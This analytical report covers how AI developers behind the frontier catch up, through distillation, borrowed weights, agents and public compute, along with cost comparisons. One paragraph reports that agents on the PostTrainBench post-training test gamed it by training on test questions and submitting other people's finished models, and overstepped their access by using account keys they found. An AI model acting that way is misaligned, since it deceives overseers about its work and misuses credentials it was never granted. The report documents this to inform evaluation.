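Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor measure of model capability, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that spillovers could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Leaders also copy followers by reading their papers and hiring their researchers, and they have more chips to apply what they learn.

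Copying probably helps followers somewhat more than leaders, because followers have more left to copy. It lets them avoid many failed experiments, but they still have to do the training run.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a follower use answers from a model better than its own, which a leader can't get from anyone else. The follower writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and collects the replies. It can discard replies that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. Then it trains its own model (the student) to produce the remaining replies.

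In the original form of distillation, the student also learns how likely the teacher thought every possible next token was. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 70%, "so" 20% and "thus" 10%. The student learns that all three are reasonable and that "therefore" is best.

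A company that uses a rival's commercial service usually gets only the text. If the teacher writes "therefore", the loss is −log q("therefore"), and the student learns nothing about the other two words at that point. This is less efficient, but a long written solution still shows the student how the teacher broke a problem into steps.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work by using R1 to write about 800,000 examples and training smaller models on them. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples total 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI reports results for four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems.

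| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept most of R1's performance on all three tests. The smallest did well on MATH but scored nearly two thirds lower than R1 on AIME. On GPQA's four-option questions, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A follower that tested only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability a tiny model can learn.

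Building these student models from scratch would have been expensive, but Alibaba had already paid for their pretraining. They had learned language, mathematics and science from trillions of tokens before distillation added reasoning skills.

### How much of a compute gap distillation can close

Epoch AI tried to measure the benefit of distillation in compute saved. Matching the Qwen students' MATH scores by pretraining alone would take at least hundreds of times as much compute, but matching their GPQA scores would take only several times as much. Results across a wider range of skills are more useful to a developer that wants a good general model. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving in tokens.

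OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distils from its larger ones, give another rough indication of how close followers can come to the frontier. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it. If distillation made a follower three times as efficient, a 12-month lag would fall to a little over six months.

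Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning. A student model that only imitates written solutions isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes during a long task. Thinking Machines used other models' outputs to start post-training, then spent most of its compute on reinforcement learning. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialist teachers of its own and distilled them into K3. A follower using the same method has to pay to train the teachers.

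Of Epoch AI's three routes, distillation has the clearest advantage for followers. It is also the one that leaders have tried hardest to block.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The Decoder lists the number of exchanges for each company and what Anthropic believes the company wanted from them. The token totals in the third column use Epoch AI's assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which Lambert suggested as a possible figure.

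| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange | Skills and data sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning steps, grading data for reinforcement learning, answers acceptable to Chinese censors |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 34 billion | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 130 billion | Programming and tool use |

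Epoch AI rounds MiniMax's total down to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's alleged total is much smaller, at under half the amount in its own R1 experiment. These totals depend on a guess about the number of tokens per exchange, and a few carefully chosen examples can be more useful than many ordinary ones.

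None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that OpenAI had separately warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate OpenAI's models.

The dispute grew after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 through an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation but argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

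Some of the evidence came from K3's own answers. The Insider reported that a screenshot showed K3 introducing itself as Claude, and that an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found it did so in a significant share of answers. Training on Claude's outputs would be expected to produce this behavior, but conversations with Claude are also widespread online, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages.

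*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that other researchers were unconvinced, citing a lack of evidence and, in some cases, K3's technical innovations. Lambert concluded from the model's quality that distillation from American companies played at most a relatively small part.

The dates support him on Fable 5. Anthropic released it about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so the public version could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer, and the exchanges Anthropic reported in February must have come from those.

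The Decoder sees K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation. A model trained on another model's outputs can't learn from them what they leave out, and Anthropic restricts what the public version of Fable 5 will do in cybersecurity. But the results don't settle the question, because K3 would also be weak at hacking if Moonshot had put less effort into it.

In September, Anthropic made a more specific accusation. It said it had traced nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users that Moonshot had secretly sent to Claude, mostly to Opus models, through 5,380 fake accounts. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot presented the answers as Kimi's and used them for training. It also accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of distillation, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot's training data included realistic prompts from its own customers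 and good answers from a competitor's models.

The accusations make it likely that some followers trained on Claude's outputs, but they don't establish how much those outputs improved the followers' models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the developers could do.

### Whether leaders can stop it

In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about attempts to copy their models. That month Kratsios issued a memorandum on distillation that called on companies and the government to share more information and work together on defences, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his concern that copying also lets developers remove a model's safeguards.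 The US government later threatened investigations and sanctions.

Blocking accounts is difficult because a request for training data can look like an ordinary programmer's request. The companies Anthropic accused also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A leader can protect itself better by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers. Followers would then lag further behind, since the best teacher model available to them would be an older one. Restricting access also costs the leader revenue and delays the benefits to everyone else.

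Even blocking accounts wouldn't stop a model's abilities from spreading indirectly, because people can use a follower's published weights without an account from the original developer. For example, Thinking Machines was entitled to train Inkling on outputs from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 partly on Claude's answers, Inkling would have gained some of Claude's abilities without Thinking Machines using Claude.

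### What coding agents contributed

Coding agents can't explain much of what DeepSeek and xAI had achieved by February 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and xAI's Grok 3 all came out before Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. The two companies may have used AI to write some code, but they did not have agents like those of 2026.

Moonshot provides direct evidence from a later model, K3. It says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation in the last stages of the model's development. A kernel is a small program that performs one type of calculation on a chip. Making kernels faster requires scarce expertise, but the work suits an agent because a computer can check whether a new version is correct and measure how long it takes.

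Moonshot also gave several models up to 24 hours each to speed up a set of kernels. It found that K3 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case study, K3 cut the running time of DeepSeek's attention kernel by 55.1%. If that kernel took up a fifth of a training run, the whole run would be only about 11% shorter.

A follower with a model like Moonshot's K3 can automate some of its engineering without a leader's permission or newest product. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train small models, K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores suggest that Moonshot's research tools were not far behind those the leaders were selling, though the leaders also had unreleased models and more chips to run them on.

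In a smaller demonstration, Thinking Machines asked its model Inkling to train itself to avoid the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training program, ran it and checked the result in about 27 minutes. This was a simple exercise with a finished model, so it provides little evidence of how the company built Inkling.

Moonshot has not published how many weeks or chip-hours its agent saved. The company's account covers only one kind of engineering, done late in the project after the team had chosen K3's design. The agent may have made K3 cheaper to train and serve, but there is much stronger evidence that Moonshot's researchers, DeepSeek's published methods and several years of practice contributed to K3.

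## Small teams, universities and public computers

The followers that came close to the frontier had thousands of chips, large sums of money, or both. Most universities, start-ups and public bodies have far less, but they can now build better systems at every budget, from tens of dollars to tens of millions.

### A 2019 model for under $50

Training GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model of 2019, took 168 hours and cost about $43,000. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's free program nanochat trains a model to match GPT-2's score on a set of standard language tests. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha puts the cost of doing this in early March 2026 at $48, for 2.02 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The price fell about 900-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.6-fold a year.

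The finished nanochat model can hold a simple conversation and run short programs, but the documentation site Mintlify compares its ability to a "kindergartener's". The project is useful for learning how each stage of training works, but not for producing a model that anyone would use at work. It also depends on resources that larger organisations give away. One of the biggest reductions in its training time, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to training text that Nvidia had published.

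In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets an AI agent improve a training program unattended. According to Fortune (2026), the agent can edit one file, has one score to improve and must keep each experiment within a fixed time. A plain text file contains its instructions, limits and stopping rule.

Karpathy ran an agent on nanochat for about two days. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that it tried roughly 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Together, these cut training time by 11%, to 1.80 hours. One added regularisation, which restrains how the network's weights grow, to a part of the network where people had overlooked its absence for months. The blog gu-log reports that the agent found the changes on a 12-layer model and that they also worked on a 24-layer one. Both models are tiny, so this is weak evidence about frontier training.

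The saving is about $5 a run at $3 per chip-hour. If the agent used eight H100s for the full two days, the search cost about $1,150, and it would take more than 200 training runs to recover that. The greater benefit is that one person could run 700 experiments without a research team. But Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had built the program and chosen the score, so his results don't show what a beginner could do.

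### Complete models for millions of dollars

The nonprofit research institute Ai2 publishes the weights, training data, code and training logs of its Olmo models, so other teams can study or repeat every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to:

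56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 = $2.75 million

This excludes salaries and the experiments on smaller models that Ai2 used to develop its recipe. The technical report has 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors. Post-training took nine of the 56 days, partly because Ai2 had to repeat stages to find settings that worked. Ai2 later produced Olmo 3.1 with another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which adds about $226,000 at the same price.

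A common rule estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for every token:

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

*UberWeb* (2026) applies the same rule to Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, which were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training even the 8-billion-parameter version took 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Ai2 used for a model four times the size.

Ai2's Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, ahead of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 at 70.9%. On graduate-level science questions it scored 57.5%, compared with Qwen's 67.3%. DeepSeek-R1, released almost a year earlier than Olmo 3.1, had scored about the same in mathematics but 14 points higher in science. Ai2 was therefore more than ten months behind DeepSeek on at least one broad test, and DeepSeek was itself following the leading labs.

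Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained a larger model with less experience. It had specialised in post-training, which needed only 64 H100s, before deciding in 2025 to pretrain its own models. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Arcee told the newsletter Interconnects that it had spent $20 million on four models in six months, including salaries, data and computing. VentureBeat reports that the company had 30 employees and had raised just under $50 million, so a failed run could have ruined it.

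Arcee AI relied on partners for chips and some of the data preparation. Its model card, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, lists Prime Intellect as the partner for 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and Datology as the data partner. The final training run took 33 days. Arcee had practised on three smaller models, and it chose the Muon optimiser partly because Moonshot had already used it on a very large one. It left out two other promising techniques because it was already trying so many new things at once.

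An early version of Arcee's model scored about 75% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above R1's score a year earlier. Arcee had aimed to match the base model of Z.ai's GLM-4.5, but Z.ai released two improved versions while Arcee was working. A team that can afford only one large training run has to choose its target months ahead and can't easily change it.

### Borrowed models and free software

Prime Intellect avoided the cost of pretraining by starting from another GLM model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of post-training and related experiments on 512 H200 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, running them for 60 days would cost about $1.5 million. The technical report has 22 authors.

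Their model scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME problems, matching Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many parameters. It also beat Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model by 8% on a coding test. The small company had improved on Z.ai's post-training, at least for some skills, but the model's general knowledge came from the base model, which Z.ai had paid to train.

Much of the software was free too. Prime Intellect used vLLM to generate the model's attempts at tasks and PyTorch to train on them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on AMD chips with Megatron-LM, a library from AMD's competitor Nvidia. For reinforcement learning, the Instella-MoE developers used Miles to manage the training and SGLang to generate answers, both of which are also free.

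Free software can still perform poorly at a larger scale. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 to write code in thousands of isolated test environments. The standard way of managing them took as long as 2.5 seconds to run a command, so the company had to build a faster system. It also found that adding machines soon stopped increasing vLLM's output, and solved this by running each machine as a separate server. The company published its training framework, so other teams can reuse much of this work.

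Gaps in publicly available training software can close quickly. When Arcee was planning Trinity Large in 2025, it found no widely available version of the Muon optimizer for training across many machines. Later that year, Prime Intellect used a free one for INTELLECT-3.

### Training over the internet

Some start-ups try to avoid data centres by combining computers in different places. The main obstacle is communication, since chips training the same model have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the usual way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of about 235,000 updates would take eight days to send and receive.

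*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reduced this traffic in two ways. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before sharing anything, then sent a summary less than 1/146 the size of the full corrections. Anyone could join, so a program checked that each contribution improved the model before accepting it. The resulting 72-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was more than two and a half years old.

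Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could help train Covenant-72B, but few hobbyists have that hardware. Pluralis Research made participation cheaper by splitting a model into pieces, so each computer had to hold only one. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 computers, most with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days.

Dividing a training run among groups of chips also wastes compute. Epoch AI cites results suggesting that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 groups might need six times as much compute for the same performance. It still thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible. The harder problem is finding enough computers. Internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so internet runs would take five and a half years to catch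 up if both trends continued. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up before 2030.

### Agents that do the whole job

A newcomer who has rented chips and downloaded a model still has to work out how to train it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do post-training alone. The agent receives a small base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, one H100, internet access and ten hours. It has to find data, write the training program and deliver a finished model. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven tests gives 28 jobs.

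In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, and the developers' own finished versions scored 51.1%. Giving the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without training, raised their score to 18.1%, only about five points below the agent's result. Rank and colleagues' prices imply that each job cost at most about $57, including the chip.

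Agents did best on narrow tasks. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to make correctly formatted requests to other software, and the resulting model scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained its version for many other uses, but a company that needs only this skill may prefer the agent's model.

Newer agents are much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for one of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

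| Who did the post-training | Average of seven tests | Requests to software | School mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% | 0% | 21.1% | 0.4% |
| Alibaba | 44.8% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 37.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 0% | 76.4% | 28.5% |

The agents' averages are getting close to Alibaba's, but the quality of any one job is hard to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol trained a model for software requests that was better than Alibaba's, while the one Kimi K3 trained was useless. The agents also trained a separate model for each test, whereas Alibaba's single model had to do everything.

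Better tools can help agents work more reliably. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that have raised scores on PostTrainBench. AutoTrainess, for example, guides the agent through planning, data preparation, training and testing. Such tools could help someone who doesn't know these steps.

A beginner might still not notice when an agent cheats. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, submitting models that someone else had finished, and using account keys they had found to generate data without permission. PostTrainBench provides a test and uses an AI judge to check for broken rules. A small business would have to write a good test of what it wants and do its own checking.

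### A model on a public supercomputer

Public money can support much larger projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, built by researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and other Swiss institutions. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre granted them time on its Alps supercomputer, where the main run used about 6 million chip-hours. That would cost about $12 million at the price Ai2 used. About 100 people contributed, including 17 in the core team.

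Even with the grant, the project needed expert engineers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre had to adapt a machine shared with climate scientists and other researchers. Its storage delivered data too unevenly for long training runs. Web crawling from the centre produced so much traffic that internet providers mistook it for an attack. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also report that the engineers worked with industry partners to deal with a fault in Nvidia's chip driver and a Linux bug that crashed machines. Without such specialists, a university with the same number of chip-hours might have wasted many of them.

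When Apertus came out in September 2025, it was well behind older models at mathematics and coding. In Ai2's tests, Apertus's base model averaged 39.7% in mathematics, compared with 62.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was 14 months older. Ai2's own Olmo 3 scored 61.9% with about a sixth of Apertus's compute. But Apertus's developers had other goals. They used training data that was about 40% in languages other than English, and they left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. A public body might reasonably value these features more than a high mathematics score.

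### How far this is from a frontier run

Building a useful model has become much cheaper, especially for an organisation that can start from someone else's weights. Reaching the frontier is harder because it depends on how much compute a developer can put into one model.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet-trained models of 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. That puts Grok 4 at roughly 6 × 10²⁶. Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴, so the frontier run was larger by a factor of

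(6 × 10²⁶) / (6.74 × 10²⁴) ≈ 89

The same calculation for the other pretrained models, with the six-operations rule, gives these results:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Grok 4's compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 89 |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 450 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 550 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,250 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 23,000 |

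Even with the whole Alps supercomputer, the Apertus team would have needed almost six years to match Grok 4's training compute. Alps has 10,752 of the chips they used, and this estimate assumes each would do about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, as in the Apertus run. A developer with better methods might reach the frontier with less compute, perhaps 10²⁶ operations, but even that would take all of Alps about a year.

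Other public programmes divide their computing among many users. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on government machines and on services that companies contribute. Europe's EuroHPC partnership supports AI factories, which offer start-ups and researchers supercomputer time and technical help. Sharing computing this way suits experiments and post-training better than one enormous training run.

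The European Union is planning much larger sites. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had announced seven AI gigafactories costing about €30 billion in total, or some €4.3 billion each. Epoch AI estimates that $30 billion would buy roughly one site capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, each gigafactory would be capable of a seventh of that, about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 70% of Grok 4's compute.

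One gigafactory could therefore support a training run close to the 2025 frontier, but only if a single project had the whole site for months. Frontier runs will also be larger by the time the sites open. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, a frontier run three years after Grok 4 would use 125 times as much compute.

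## What chips, staff and AI tools cost

A leading developer pays for much more than its largest training run. Compute costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. In 2025, Anthropic had about $4.5 billion of revenue and spent about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on training models. Epoch AI took these figures from press reports.

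Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and Epoch AI finds an even wider gap for OpenAI. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Companies worldwide invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI computing, and Epoch AI estimates the total supply at the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips.

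The leaders can pay for part of this from sales. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by August 2026. A newcomer has to persuade investors to cover the whole cost before it has a product, and the money may still not be enough. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a May 2026 essay from Second Thoughts, counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model requires, and describes three of them as having little to show for it.

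A newcomer with money can rent compute instead of building a data centre. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies, and OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, leaving most of it to others. But a start-up that wants a large block of chips may have to outbid the leading developers, which also rent. SpaceX, for example, leases some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

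### Experiments and final runs

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the cost of the models each company released. They estimated that cost with this formula:

cost = operations / (chip's top speed per hour × share of that speed achieved) × price per chip-hour

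They then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The dollar amounts in the last two columns follow from their percentages.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Experiments and other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
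| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as either Chinese company on final training runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. Comparing only the compute used for released models therefore understates how far ahead a leader is.

A follower that learns from the leaders which ideas work should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share is uncertain because much of it comes from one video model that may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, its share would be at least 12.2%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

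Chips also sit idle while staff fix bugs or wait for results, which happens more often during experiments than during final runs. Final runs would therefore account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent.

### Why a small final run can need a large research budget

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company's final training runs were smaller than outsiders had thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

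For comparison, training Grok 4 took roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations. At the speed the Swiss Apertus team got from its chips, and at $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $180 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost much less to train, at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2025). That is around 1% of what the company spent on training in 2025.

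A newcomer might need more than $180 million to build a frontier model, because these figures, like DeepSeek's famous training cost, leave out the search for methods that work. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on experiments and finds a method that cuts the cost of its final run from $600 million to $150 million. Its total spending rises from $600 million to $1.15 billion, but it can use the method again in later models. A follower that learns the method pays $150 million for the same model, while one that doesn't has to pay $600 million or repeat the search.

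Some of the improvement also comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss, measured before any reinforcement learning, with their scores on Anthropic's AECI. IT之家 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI raised the score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, so this gain is equivalent to having 30 times as much. GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A follower that has a good base model and can pay for reinforcement learning can therefore gain a lot from it.

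Kaplan doesn't conclude that chips have stopped mattering. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Who benefits from better algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models from different years on a single scale of capability and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $180 million to train today would cost $30 million in a year and $5 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. This is the strongest reason to expect that more organisations will be able to afford any given level of capability over time.

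The sixfold estimate is twice the gain that Genewein and colleagues assumed. Using it in their calculation raises the yearly growth in effective compute to 1.5 × 2.5 × 6 = 22.5 times. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would then be nine months behind instead of about a year, assuming both developers benefit equally from better algorithms.

AI tools may not lower the barriers to building frontier AI systems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most gains in algorithmic efficiency came from methods that save more compute as models get larger. Developers that kept training at the largest sizes became tens of thousands of times more efficient over the period studied. For developers that stayed small, algorithms improved at a rate much closer to that of hardware.

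Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simple equations, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the usual one, C = A × T, better algorithms help everyone by the same factor. In the other, C = min(A, T) × T, a developer can use better algorithms only if it has enough compute. They describe the second equation as an extreme case. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and the quality of the algorithms available to both rises from 10 to 100:

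| Equation | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A × T | 1,000 → 10,000 | 100 → 1,000 | 10 times, unchanged |
| C = min(A, T) × T | 1,000 → 10,000 | 100 → 100 | 10 times → 100 times |

In the second case, AI tools that discovered excellent algorithms and gave them to everybody would widen the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods that work best at large scale are also harder for a small developer to find, because small tests may not reveal their value. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers designed methods for large models because they were training larger and larger models, which may explain why researchers have found so many methods of this kind. If so, developers with few chips might use AI tools to look for methods that suit small budgets, which the leading developers have had less reason to study.

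*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested earlier data for one form of dependence on scale, a change in how quickly performance improves with size, and found a negligible effect. The later study is more worrying for newcomers, but the two disagree, so neither the sixfold gain nor its dependence on scale is settled.

About half of 36 pretraining innovations could have been developed under severe limits on compute, according to estimates by Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. However, the compute needed for the most compute-intensive innovations has doubled each year, so a developer with a fixed supply of chips can test a shrinking share of the ideas that the leaders test.

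### The price of AI researchers

AI agents can do some of the work of a research team, but heavy use is expensive. OpenAI values its staff's use of agents at the list prices outside customers pay. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for September and October 2026. The last column assumes 250 working days.

| Use of agents per day | Mid-August | September | October | A year at October's rate |
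|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost 1.7 times OpenAI's junior research salary of about $350,000, and a 90th-percentile researcher's agents cost 16 times that salary.

A start-up with 50 researchers who used agents as much as OpenAI's median researcher would pay $30 million a year for them. That is about what Z.ai or MiniMax spent on final training runs, and more than the $20 million Arcee AI spent on four models, including salaries. The start-up would probably use agents much less and get less help from them.

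OpenAI's cost of running its own models is the chips and electricity, plus the value of whatever else those chips could have done, rather than the list price. If list prices were twice the running cost, the median researcher's agents would cost OpenAI $300,000 a year instead of $600,000. OpenAI's researchers also use new models before competitors can buy them. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

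In another survey, OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Under Greenblatt's formula for research speed, losing 40% of labour would slow research by about 25%, and losing 30% of compute would slow it by about 15%. Agents worth as much as either loss would make research about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as it would be without them, well below the 1.7 times implied by METR's figures for Anthropic. The questions were hypothetical, and three months is a short time, so staff may not have considered the slower effects of losing either resource. But they were less willing to give up chips than colleagues, which is a bad sign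 for a follower that hopes to replace chips with AI labour.

Individuals can get agents much more cheaply than companies can. Willison calculates in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that two $100 monthly subscriptions gave him $2,180 worth of use in 30 days. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than that in a day. Willison also found that large business customers now pay list prices. ITPro reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped employees' use.

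A team can also run an open-weight model on rented chips. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much per task as Claude Opus 4.6. At that ratio, the 50-person start-up's bill would fall from $30 million to about $12 million, but its agents would be some months behind the best.

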